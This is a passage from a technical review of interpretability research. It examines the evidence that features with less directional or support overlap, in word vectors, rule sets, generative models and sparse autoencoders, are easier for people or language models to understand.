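The 14-point difference is between two and four standard errors, depending on how strongly the judges tended to miss the same questions. It can't be due to non-negativity, because these sparse vectors could have negative entries. But the sparse vectors had ten to twenty times as many dimensions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of smaller support from the effect of more dimensions.

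*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) starts from studies in which people listed the properties of words and concepts. People named a few characteristic properties, with "limited overlap between different words", and hardly ever mentioned what a thing lacks. For example, someone describing Pittsburgh may mention its bridges but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty. The paper infers from this that interpretable vectors should be sparse and non-negative. Although this argument is about overlap between words, the paper's test is about the dimensions of the vectors.

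SPINE is a sparse autoencoder for word vectors, an earlier form of those now used on language models. It turns a 300-dimensional vector into one with 1,000 dimensions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Subramanian and colleagues compared it with the original dense vectors and with Faruqui and colleagues' sparse-coding method, also set to produce 1,000 dimensions. They tested 300 random dimensions from each SPINE and sparse-coding condition and ran similar tests on the dense vectors. For each test, they took the majority answer of three Mechanical Turk workers. They collected 5,400 answers across all conditions.

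| Starting vectors | Dense | Sparse coding (Faruqui and colleagues' method) | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The methods in the last two columns both produce sparse vectors of the same length, and Subramanian and colleagues describe both as non-negative, but SPINE's dimensions were far easier to understand. For GloVe, the sparse-coding method scored only five points higher than dense vectors, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. Small support, non-negativity and extra length together were therefore not enough to make dimensions clear.

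SPINE probably led partly because its researchers chose the settings with the highest automated coherence, subject to a cap on reconstruction error. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method to predict how similar pairs of words are. Coherence estimates whether a dimension's top words belong together, which is nearly what people judge in the intrusion test. Choosing settings by coherence therefore gave SPINE an advantage unrelated to overlap.

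The results also depend on which dimensions people see. Dense vectors scored 57% in Faruqui and colleagues' study and close to chance in the later one. The earlier study used the dimensions with the most variance, while the later one used a random sample. This may explain much of the gap, although the studies also used different vectors and vocabularies.

On the dense vectors, workers agreed with each other more often than chance, even though their accuracy was near chance. All three workers chose the same word on 22% of the GloVe questions, while random guesses would coincide on only 4%, so they must often have agreed on a wrong word. People can find an odd one out in any five words by seeing a pattern that the dimension doesn't have.

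In one respect, both studies count against the assumption about overlap, because people did better with the dictionary that had more directional overlap. The dimensions of a dense vector are the axes of its space, so their directions are exactly perpendicular, but as with the rotated dictionary, this did not make the dimensions clear. The directions of the sparse codes must overlap. In a 300-dimensional space, the Welch bound implies that their root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.055 for the code with 3,000 entries and at least 0.048 for SPINE's 1,000 entries.

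Support overlap between dimensions probably fell, since dimensions that are non-zero for fewer words will coincide on fewer words, but neither group measured it. Faruqui and colleagues looked at overlap between words in a set of 500-dimensional vectors. Three animal names had 102 active dimensions in common, while three city names were mostly distinct. The animal names were far from typical, since the vectors averaged only about ten active dimensions, but related words could still share many dimensions even in this sparse set.

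The intrusion test stops working when each dimension's support is a single word. Subramanian and colleagues remark that with as many dimensions as words, each word could have its own dimension, and they expect such vectors to be highly interpretable. The supports would be disjoint and the directions perpendicular. But a question about the "poodle" dimension would contain "poodle", three arbitrary words and an intruder, so participants could only guess. Dimensions score better on the test when several related words share them. In less extreme cases, Subramanian and colleagues found that vectors with 2,000 or more dimensions were more interpretable than vectors with 500.

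Two later studies suggest that the choice of method and the presence of a label matter as well. In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), SPINE with 1,000 dimensions and a graph-based model with 4,708 performed equally well on an intrusion test with 200 sampled dimensions, so the extra dimensions brought no visible advantage. *Word Equations* (2020) tested vectors in which each dimension is labelled with a word, such as "ant". People found the intruder significantly more often when they saw the label (p = 0.04), which gave them more information without changing the dimension or its neighbours. With labels, these vectors also beat a sparse-coding baseline.

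These studies all bear on the single-feature claim. They support a link between a sparse, well-tuned code and clear dimensions, but they don't show whether less overlap contributes to that link.

### If-then rules

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) trained models to avoid overlap between rules. A decision set is a collection of independent rules, such as "if the patient smokes, has a respiratory illness and is at least 50, then lung cancer". When two rules cover the same case, the model needs a tie-break, and Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that such overlap makes the boundaries between classes harder for a reader to see. Their training objective rewards accuracy, few rules, short rules, coverage of every class and little overlap.

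They tested the result on 47 students in a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. In a decision list, an "else" joins the rules, so each rule applies only to patients no earlier rule covered. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether some symptoms were enough for a diagnosis, and wrote two descriptions of the patients with a given disease. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and the analysis left out the roughly one in ten on which they disagreed.

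| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Overlap | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Average rule length | 3.17 conditions | 8.46 conditions |
| Number of rules | 12 | 11 |

Students understood the decision set far better than the decision list, and only the decision set had overlapping rules. Rules in a list can't overlap, because "else" limits each rule to cases that no earlier rule covers. Each rule therefore implicitly includes the negation of all the rules above it. Lakkaraju and colleagues count these earlier conditions towards a rule's length because a reader has to take them into account, which is why the average length in a list is so high.

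Absorption leaves the same kind of hidden exception in an SAE feature. One of the students' most common errors with lists was to describe a rule without the negations that the earlier rules impose. SAE features are not rules, but if anything, hidden exceptions should be harder to handle in an SAE. The students could in principle have worked out every exception from the page, which a reader of an SAE feature cannot do.

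Length, structure and overlap all differed between the two models, so the study can't say what overlap does on its own. Lakkaraju and colleagues did build the comparison that could. They trained versions of the decision set with one part of the objective left out:

| Left out of the objective | Overlap | Rule length | Rules | Share of classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.09 | 3.17 | 12 | 100% |
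| low overlap | 0.16 | 3.54 | 11 | 100% |
| few and short rules | 0.04 | 6.88 | 14 | 100% |
| covering every class | 0.01 | 3.09 | 10 | 83% |

The first two rows differ mainly in overlap, with almost the same length and number of rules and nearly identical predictive performance. Showing both to students would have been a fair test of the whole-dictionary claim, but the user study only compared the full decision set with the list. The other rows show that overlap can also be reduced easily by adding conditions until rules rarely coincide, or by no longer describing a rare disease, but neither would help a reader.

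The reported overlap of 0.09 makes much more sense as the share of patients who satisfy more than one rule than as an average over pairs of rules, which is what the printed formula calculates. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so an average of 0.09 would mean about six overlapping pairs per patient. But Lakkaraju and colleagues also state that ties and uncovered cases together make up at most 22% of cases, and 13% of patients were uncovered. That leaves at most 9% with a tie, and each of them would have to satisfy all 12 rules to produce that average.

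Later work also aimed for low overlap. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) calls small overlap the key property of these decision sets, arguing that overlapping rules create ambiguity. That is a reasonable argument about conflicting rules, but the user study doesn't support it. The true-or-false questions that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe are about whether certain symptoms are sufficient for a diagnosis, and a student can usually answer them by reading one rule. Questions about patients who satisfy two rules with different diagnoses would have shown whether overlap confuses anyone.

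### Image generators

A generative model turns a short list of numbers into an image or other example. Researchers call it disentangled if each number controls one property, such as size or position, and entangled if several numbers affect the same properties. This distinction is similar to the one between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but it concerns known properties instead of features.

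Two common scores require a dataset whose true properties, or factors, are known. The DCI disentanglement score looks at each dimension. If $p_{ij}$ is factor $j$'s share of the importance that dimension $i$ has for predicting the $K$ factors, the dimension's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}$$

A dimension scores 1 if it carries a single factor and 0 if it carries all of them equally. With five factors, a dimension split evenly between two of them scores 0.57. The model's score is a weighted average of the scores of its dimensions.

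The mutual information gap (MIG) is calculated for each factor instead. It is the difference between how much information the most informative and second most informative dimensions carry about the factor, divided by the factor's entropy. The two scores can disagree completely. If two dimensions encode size equally well and nothing else, each has a perfect DCI score because it doesn't mix factors, but the MIG for size is 0 because one of the dimensions is redundant.

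Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, compared these scores with what people could do. Participants saw a target and a second example, and moved a slider for each dimension until the second example matched the target. They could skip a question after 30 seconds. One dataset, dSprites, has simple images that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other, Sinelines, has curves that combine a straight line and a wave. For each dataset, the researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training regularises the dimensions, and a "ground truth" model whose five sliders control the true factors.

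Ninety Mechanical Turk workers took part in this stage, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, and each worked with all three models. The reconstruction task gave these results:

| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
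| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

This is the best of the older evidence that less mixing helps people. The models rank in the same order by DCI score as by the number of questions people solved. All the models have five dimensions and none is sparse, so width and support size can't explain the differences. But the ground-truth sliders are also familiar concepts that a person chose, and that alone might make them easy to use.

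The two VAEs show why familiarity matters. They have the same DCI score, yet people found the one for dSprites much harder. The Sinelines VAE had separated the line's slope and height from each other and from the wave. The dSprites VAE had two sliders that moved the shape diagonally, which confused a participant who thought aloud while using it. Two diagonal coordinates can describe a position as completely as a horizontal and a vertical one, with no more overlap, but people aren't used to thinking of position that way.

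A different task removed the advantage. Other workers saw one example at a time and judged whether a particular dimension was low, medium or high, using sample images for each level. On dSprites they were right 75% of the time for the ground truth and 61% for the autoencoder. On Sinelines they were right 65% of the time for the ground truth and 81% for the autoencoder. Participants who thought aloud said they had matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the dimension meant. Some true factors were also nearly impossible to judge this way; for example, a rotation close to 0 degrees looks the same as one close to 360.

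The first task involves all dimensions at once, while the second involves only one. At face value, the study supports the claim about whole dictionaries but gives no clear support to the claim about single features. That negative result is weak evidence, though, because the second task was flawed.

Part of the disentangled model's advantage may come from editing, which reconstruction also involves. Some participants who gave up on understanding a model moved one slider at a time and watched whether the match improved. This strategy works better when sliders don't interfere. If two sliders move the example in perpendicular directions, setting each once is enough. If the directions have a cosine of 0.6, like chess and dog, each further pass over the two sliders leaves 36% of the remaining error, and at 0.8 it leaves 64%. Real generators are not linear, so these figures are only illustrative.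 Even a participant with no idea what the sliders mean would therefore solve more questions with the disentangled model.

Ross and colleagues consider a related objection, that some models are easier because they can produce fewer different images. They answer it with cases where the more expressive model did better, but this doesn't address interference between sliders. Participants' comments are stronger evidence of understanding. One participant named all five of the ground-truth sliders for dSprites during the first question, but could not say what the autoencoder's sliders did. So participants understood the sliders in some cases, but the solving rates reflect both understanding and ease of editing.

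A second stage used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits without known factors, where neither DCI nor MIG is available. Each of 105 workers used one model:

| Model with five dimensions | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% |
| VAE | 40% |
| InfoGAN | 51% |
| β-TCVAE | 62% |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% |

The semi-supervised model had learned from labelled digits, and one of its controls set the digit. All ten participants in a think-aloud version of the study mentioned that this control was useful. Much of the model's lead therefore came from a human concept that the researchers had built in.

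The VAE and the β-TCVAE give a cleaner comparison, because the β-TCVAE is a VAE with an added penalty on statistical dependence between dimensions. The 22-point gap between them is about two standard errors with 15 people per model, which is suggestive at best in a study that ran several hundred statistical tests. The penalty also raised the reconstruction error from 16.2 to 25.4. The β-TCVAE could therefore produce a narrower range of images, which makes a target easier to match by trial and error, even without understanding the sliders.

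## What comparisons across trained networks have found

Recent studies have compared existing large networks, or the features within them, by how well people or language models understand them. This gives researchers thousands of features to work with, but existing networks differ in many ways at once, so any correlation has several possible explanations. Most of these studies also measure something related to overlap, such as how much of an image a feature covers, rather than how much two features overlap.

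### Features that fire in small parts of an image

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which train on broader tasks and serve many purposes. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer of each model and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants in the pointing and describing tasks. The models' median scores were:

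| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Variation the SAE reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 71% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 72% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 82% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 80% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 90% |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every human measure. To explain the differences, Colin and colleagues looked at locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. They applied the Hoyer measure to heatmaps of each feature and averaged the results by model. Locality correlated with pointing (0.91, p = 0.011), plausibility (0.99, p < 0.001) and agreement (0.82, p = 0.048). They suggest that a feature with a small active region gives people something definite to look at, such as part of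 an object, whereas a diffuse feature leaves them to guess what a large region has in common.

The Hoyer measure is high when few pixels are active, even if those pixels are scattered. Colin and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the size of the heatmap file after lossless compression, because grouped activity compresses better than scattered activity. File size had correlations of −0.64 with pointing, −0.52 with plausibility and −0.88 with agreement. All three have the expected sign, but only the last is statistically significant. A small file is also ambiguous, since a heatmap with a single bright pixel and a uniform one both compress very well.

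Locality describes the size of one feature's support within an image, not how much the supports of two features overlap. In an image with 196 patches, two features that fire equally strongly on the same four patches only each have a Hoyer value of 0.92, but their supports overlap completely. If one feature fires evenly across the left half of the image and another across the right half, each has a Hoyer value of only 0.32, but their supports don't overlap. The first pair would rank higher under the locality result, and the second would rank higher if low support overlap were preferred.

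### How much six models can show

The paper calls its coefficients Spearman's, which compare rankings, but this can't be right. For six models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum is always an even number, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829. None of them rounds to 0.91, 0.99 or 0.82. The three human measures have no ties, and ties in locality could not produce all three coefficients. They are probably ordinary linear correlations.

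The type of correlation matters for the weakest result, the 0.82 for agreement. With six models, the nearest possible rank correlation is 0.829, which has an exact p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the coefficients are linear correlations, their approximate 95% confidence intervals are wide for pointing (0.38 to 0.99) and agreement (0.03 to 0.98), and narrower for plausibility (0.91 to nearly 1).

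In all, Colin and colleagues report tests of 11 predictors for each of three outcomes. The predictors include task performance, the two heatmap measures and several kinds of similarity to human perception. Seven of the 33 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with one or two expected by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility would survive a strict correction for 33 tests.

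A bigger difficulty is that six models leave room for rival explanations. The last two rows of this table come from the models' scores above:

| Predictor | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality (Hoyer) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Similarity to human judgments of broad categories | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Whether the model learned from labels (yes or no) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
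| Variation the SAE reconstructs | −0.76 | −0.94 | −0.60 |

Whether a model learned from labels predicts agreement better than locality does. The SAE's reconstruction quality predicts plausibility almost as well as locality, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction can't explain the pointing scores, because ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly the same reconstruction quality but their pointing scores differ by 5.7 points. The argument is fair for pointing but doesn't apply to plausibility, on which the two models score almost the same.

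The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 also complicates the explanation. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and Colin and colleagues treat its better results as promising. DINOv3's pointing score is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's, but its plausibility is only 0.001 higher. If plausibility and locality have a linear correlation of 0.99, the two models must differ in locality by less than one standard deviation. Their pointing scores differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, so locality can explain only part of DINOv3's lead.

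The heatmaps may also contribute to the correlations. Colin and colleagues used them to measure locality, show participants where a feature fires, and score the clicks. If the method produces blurrier heatmaps for some models, those models' features will look more diffuse and people will also find them harder to learn. They rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap, but participants had learned the features from the original ones.

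Colin and colleagues report the correlation only across models. A correlation within each model would be more informative. They tested nearly 6,000 features and had heatmaps for them, so they could have checked whether people understand a model's more local features better than its less local ones.

The choice of features also limits the result. Excluding features that fired on more than 10% of patches removed only a few candidates, but these were the most active ones, which are not necessarily the most diffuse. For example, a feature that fires on every patch of 1% of images and a feature that fires on two of the 196 patches in every image both fire on about 1% of patches, but the first is as diffuse as possible and the second is very local.

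Colin and colleagues compared each model's representations with people's judgments of how alike various objects are. Models that agreed more with people about broad categories had features that people understood better. Such a model places related things close together, so its related features may well have overlapping directions. The study didn't measure the angles between features, but this result doesn't support the idea that understandable models keep all their features apart. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and agreement with human judgments may vary together, and six models are too few to separate them.

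They also checked whether features recur when an SAE is trained with another random seed. They counted a feature as stable if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some feature in the second SAE's dictionary. DINOv2 had the largest share of stable features (84%) but the lowest pointing score. Restricting the analysis to stable features changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points. A close match between dictionaries therefore seems to be a poor indicator of whether people can find where a feature fires.

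### Dominant features in sparse autoencoders

Zhang and Wang come closer to comparing overlap with interpretability, because they measured both in more than 600 SAEs trained on language models. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of an input's total activation that comes from the feature. If a feature has an activation of 2 on an input where all activations add up to 50, its share on that input is 4%.

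The test of interpretability was a ranking task. A language model writes a short description of a feature, then uses only that description to rank three new texts that activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly. There are six possible orders, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 17%. In a check on 80 synthetic features, the correct description scored higher than one that swapped strong and moderate activation for all 80. In tests based only on whether a feature fires, the correct description scored higher for at most 22.

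The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This 2.3-point difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference varied considerably between types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

The dominant quarter of features also had more close neighbours. For each type of SAE, the next table shows the difference in accuracy between dominant features and the rest, and the share of close pairs (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) that lay in the dominant quarter. This share counts only pairs whose members are in the same quarter, so an even spread would give 25%.

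| Type of SAE | Difference in accuracy (points) | Share of close pairs in the dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | −5.9 | 66% |
| TopK | −5.1 | 77% |
| Matryoshka | −4.0 | 84% |
| P-anneal | −3.2 | 86% |
| Standard ReLU | −1.1 | 64% |
| JumpReLU | +1.1 | 52% |
| Gated | +1.7 | 59% |

Zhang and Wang report the two findings separately and don't test whether the redundant features are the ones that scored badly. In a rough comparison using the table, types of SAE with more redundancy among their dominant features tended to have a larger deficit in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.61, which isn't statistically significant with seven types. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs also had medians of 1,383 and 682 active features, compared with 100 or fewer for the three types at the top of the table, so differences in sparsity could explain the pattern.

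Another calculation suggests that redundancy causes little of the deficit. Depending on the type of SAE, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the features in the dominant quarter had a neighbour above the 0.7 threshold. Even if all of these features scored at chance, the quarter's average would fall by at most 1.8 points in the type with the most redundancy, and by less than one point in the other six. Most of the features that scored worse must therefore have had no close neighbour, unless the tested features were much more redundant than the quarter as a whole. That is possible because Zhang and Wang tested only features that fired on at least 80 short texts. Redundancy was also much more common in some SAEs. In a standard SAE with 65,536 entries, trained on a very small model that writes children's stories, 28.6% of the dominant quarter had a close neighbour.

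Dominance and redundancy may still have a common cause, which is how general a feature is. A general feature such as "dog" contributes to many texts, so it is likely to be dominant. It is also likely to have close neighbours, such as features for particular breeds, and is harder to summarise in a sentence than a "poodle" feature. In this case, reducing the overlap might not make the dog feature clearer.

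Pairs of features with close decoder directions also differ in how much the positions where they fire overlap. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of close pairs fired at largely separate positions in the text, while in 15.3% one feature's positions lay mostly within the other's. The first group includes what they call feature sharding, where several features write nearly the same direction in different contexts, like the Pythia features for "the" and for possessives. Close pairs of dominant features had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for close pairs among the rest. Dominant features with similar decoder directions therefore seem especially likely to respond to different inputs.

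### How far to trust the dominance result

The ranking test used only language models, with no human participants. In the main study, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the descriptions and ranked the features. Its instructions allowed 15 words per description, but the descriptions averaged about 23. The average deficit remained when Zhang and Wang used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for either or both jobs on six SAEs, and when they allowed longer descriptions. These checks make it less likely that the result comes from one weak judge, but they don't show how much harder people would find the dominant features.

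Zhang and Wang avoided the need for a judge by generating data from 128 known concepts and training 105 SAEs on it. For each feature, they took its correlation with the concept it matched best and subtracted its correlation with the second best. A large gap means that the feature represents one concept. Dominant features had significantly smaller gaps in 71 of the 105 SAEs, which suggests that they mix concepts more often, at least in synthetic data. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed the effect, although the JumpReLU SAEs trained on language models had not. Zhang and Wang attribute the discrepancy to the number of active features, which they controlled in the synthetic experiment.

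The choice of texts for the ranking task may have put dominant features at a disadvantage. According to the appendix, the strong and moderate groups each contain 20 texts from the upper half of a feature's remaining texts. If the two groups are adjacent in the ranking, they will be almost equally strong for a feature that fires on thousands of texts, but will cover much more of the range for a feature that fires on only 80. The order would then be harder to guess for frequent features, however clear their meaning. Comparing features that fire equally often is the best way to avoid this problem.

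### Firing rate and sparsity

Zhang and Wang compared features with matched firing rates and still found a deficit among dominant features. A feature's dominance is its firing rate multiplied by its average share of activation when it fires. A feature that fires on half of all inputs with a 1% share is therefore as dominant as one that fires on 5% of inputs with a 10% share. When firing rates are matched, differences in dominance come only from differences in share, so features that take up a large share when they fire seem harder to describe than equally frequent features that take up less.

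The result shows that firing rate doesn't explain the whole deficit, but firing rate may still matter, and the result doesn't show how interpretability changes as it rises. Sun and colleagues could explain some very frequent (dense) features, but fewer than half. In the typical SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, well under 0.1% of features fired more than 90% of the time, but in one SAE 10% did. An average over a whole dictionary can therefore include many very frequent features in one SAE and almost none in another.

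Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs tended to concentrate activation in fewer features. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, this held for 17 of 18 combinations of SAE type and width. Across all SAEs, the ten most frequently firing features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. Part of the trend with sparsity arises simply because fewer features are active. If 200 equally strong features are active, each supplies 0.5% of the activation, but if 50 are active, each supplies 2%. The trend therefore doesn't by itself show that training has made the most frequently firing features represent more concepts.

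Sparsity had little consistent relation to the interpretability score. Zhang and Wang correlated the two separately in each of 88 groups of SAEs with the same type and width. Sparser SAEs did better in 53 groups and worse in 35. Among dominant features, they did better in only 38 groups and worse in 50. Only 3.4% of the correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. However, most groups had only three to six levels of sparsity, so the tests could have missed a moderate effect.

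This is indirect evidence about support overlap. Average shared firing depends heavily on the number of active features, so the sparser SAEs in each group almost certainly had less of it. If shared firing strongly affected interpretability, their scores should have been consistently higher. But the test examined one feature at a time, so it couldn't have detected confusion between features that fire together.

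### Neurons compared with dictionary features

The most direct human evidence that dictionaries help comes from *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), which compared neurons with dictionary features in two older vision networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Across three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses in a forced-choice task. They recognised the pattern behind dictionary features more reliably than the pattern behind neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. An earlier comparison in a language model, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023), also favoured dictionary features, but it relied on one researcher's ratings of 162 neurons and features.

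The dictionaries in the vision study didn't come from SAEs. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ as

$$A \approx Z D^\top, \qquad Z \geq 0,\; D \geq 0$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $Z$ contains each feature's strength on each image. Because no entry can be negative, two directions are perpendicular only if they have no neurons in common, and otherwise their cosine is above zero.

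Neurons are the axes of the space, so their directions are always perpendicular and no two share a neuron. The dictionary features could not overlap less than this and almost certainly overlapped more in direction, but people found them clearer. The features of the sparse word vectors almost certainly overlapped more in direction too, and people did better with them. Since the advantage of a dictionary can't come from lower directional overlap, it must come from directions that match recurring patterns better.

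The way the researchers chose the features may have increased the features' advantage over neurons. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten features from that layer's activations on them. They tested only the feature that was most often the strongest on those images. One group of participants therefore judged everything a neuron responded to, while another judged only the most common pattern among those images. The other nine features could have been less clear. The study shows that a dictionary can find an understandable pattern behind a neuron, but not that all the features in a dictionary are equally understandable.

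It also shows why neurons are a poor basis for comparing networks. The researchers applied the Hoyer measure to each feature's direction, where a high value means that few neurons carry the feature. ResNet50's features were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, which they interpret as more superposition. This hid a difference between the networks when people judged neurons, but when they judged dictionary features, ResNet50 was more interpretable, even though its neurons mixed features more. Two networks can't establish a trend, but the result fits the earlier distinction between reading neurons and reading features.

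Differences in average interpretability between networks may come mainly from their least interpretable neurons. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues found this when they compared vision models using their automated score. Most models had many interpretable neurons, but some had a longer tail of highly uninterpretable ones. Suppose people are right 85% of the time on clear neurons and 50% on unclear ones. A model with 6% unclear neurons would then average about 83%, and one with 14% about 80%, even though the clear neurons are equally easy to understand in both.

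Researchers often attribute this tail of low-scoring neurons to superposition, but a low interpretability score doesn't show that a neuron carries several features. If they are right, overlap might matter a great deal for a small group of neurons and hardly at all for the rest. The correlation between overlap and interpretability across all neurons could then be weak even though overlap explains the lowest scores. Comparing overlap in the least interpretable neurons with overlap in the others would be more informative.

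Two sets of directions can also differ in interpretability when neither has any directional overlap. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. The paper reports that the principal components are more interpretable than the neurons. Directional overlap can't explain the difference, because the cosine between any two different directions is zero in both sets. Support overlap might explain it, because the strengths of principal components are uncorrelated across the data, which is not generally true of neurons.

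## What happened when researchers reduced overlap on purpose

Several groups have trained SAEs with a penalty on overlap and compared them with SAEs trained without it. This tests the effect of overlap more directly than comparing existing networks, which also differ in many other ways. In the two studies with the fullest results, the penalty reduced overlap, but language models mostly described individual features no better. Some edits to the network's behaviour became more reliable. Neither study compared how well people understood features with and without the penalty.

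### A penalty on every pair of directions

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, describe the later version of an experiment that they first published in February 2026. They took a public SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on mathematical word problems, with 20 features active at a time. To the reconstruction error they added

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2$$

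which is the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of decoder directions. They trained four SAEs, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then froze each decoder, inserted the SAE into the language model so that all information passed through it, and adjusted the model around it.

All four SAEs started from the same SAE, and the features that the researchers report kept their positions in the dictionary, so the penalised SAEs are less likely to have learned entirely different concepts. But the researchers trained only one SAE per penalty strength, so they cannot separate the penalty's effect from chance variation between training runs.

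Overlap fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose, and accuracy on school maths problems did not change significantly. Miller and colleagues measured overlap as a total over all pairs in a random sample, so a few close neighbours hardly affect the total.

The penalty has a similar weakness because each training step applied it to only 1,024 random features, and any given pair was sampled together about once in 4,100 steps. If each step used 16 problems, as the settings suggest, training took about 23,000 steps, and the penalty acted on each pair about six times. It probably reduced overlap shared by many features more than it separated close neighbours, which are the features a reader is most likely to confuse.

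### Descriptions of the penalised features

The two versions of the paper differ in where the SAE sits and in which results they include:

| | February version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the SAE | after layer 12 | after layer 13 |
| Matching a description to one of five snippets | about 40% at every strength | 37–47%, with no significant differences |
| Average similarity between descriptions | fell, within the range 0.58–0.60 | not included |
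| Successful name swaps, no penalty and strongest penalty | 60.1% and 70.9% | 62.2% and 74.9% |

In the matching test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a description of each feature from snippets that activate it. The same model then chose which of five snippets best fit the description. Penalizing overlap did not measurably improve the results, so the test does not support the claim that a single feature is easier to understand when it overlaps less with others.

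The test could easily have missed a moderate gain, though. With a chance level of 20%, a judge would reach 40% accuracy by identifying the right answer only a quarter of the time and guessing at random otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B also did far worse than people in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test. The later version scored 300 descriptions. If it scored that many for each penalty strength, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

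Neither version explains how the researchers chose the four wrong snippets. If they took them from random features, the snippets would almost never include one from the target's nearest neighbour. All the snippets come from maths problems, so they are harder to tell apart than unrelated web pages, but the judge would still rarely have to distinguish one first name from another. The prompt printed in the February version also lists eight snippets instead of five, which would lower chance accuracy from 20% to 12.5%.

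The fall in similarity between descriptions, which is at most 0.02, is the only result that bears on the dictionary as a whole. Every pair of descriptions might have become slightly less alike, or 5% of the pairs might have gone from identical to only as similar as a typical pair. The second change would help a reader who keeps seeing the same label, but the first might not be noticeable. Counting how many features share a label, as McCann did, would distinguish the two. Nobody tested whether the more distinct descriptions made it easier to follow what the network was doing.

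### Replacing one name with another

To test editing, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names and chose 30 maths problems about a man or boy. Wherever a name occurred, they switched off its feature and added the direction for another name at a strength of 200. Trying every combination gave 3,960 examples. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise solve the problem as before.

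In the later version, the share of answers containing the new name rose with each increase in $\lambda$, from 62.2% without the penalty to 74.9% with the strongest one. The old name almost never remained. Less interference between the names could explain the gain, but the paper does not give the cosines between the 12 features, so we can't tell whether the penalty reduced their overlap.

An edit that hits its target more often doesn't necessarily have fewer side effects, and the evidence on side effects is weaker. One measure is how much of the original wording survives the edit in the same order. The other is how much the mix of active features changes, on a scale where 0 means no change:

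| $\lambda$ | Wording that survives | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 74.6% | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 73.0% | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.3% | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the two weaker penalties did worse. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty got stronger, so if lower overlap reduced side effects, both measures should have improved steadily too.

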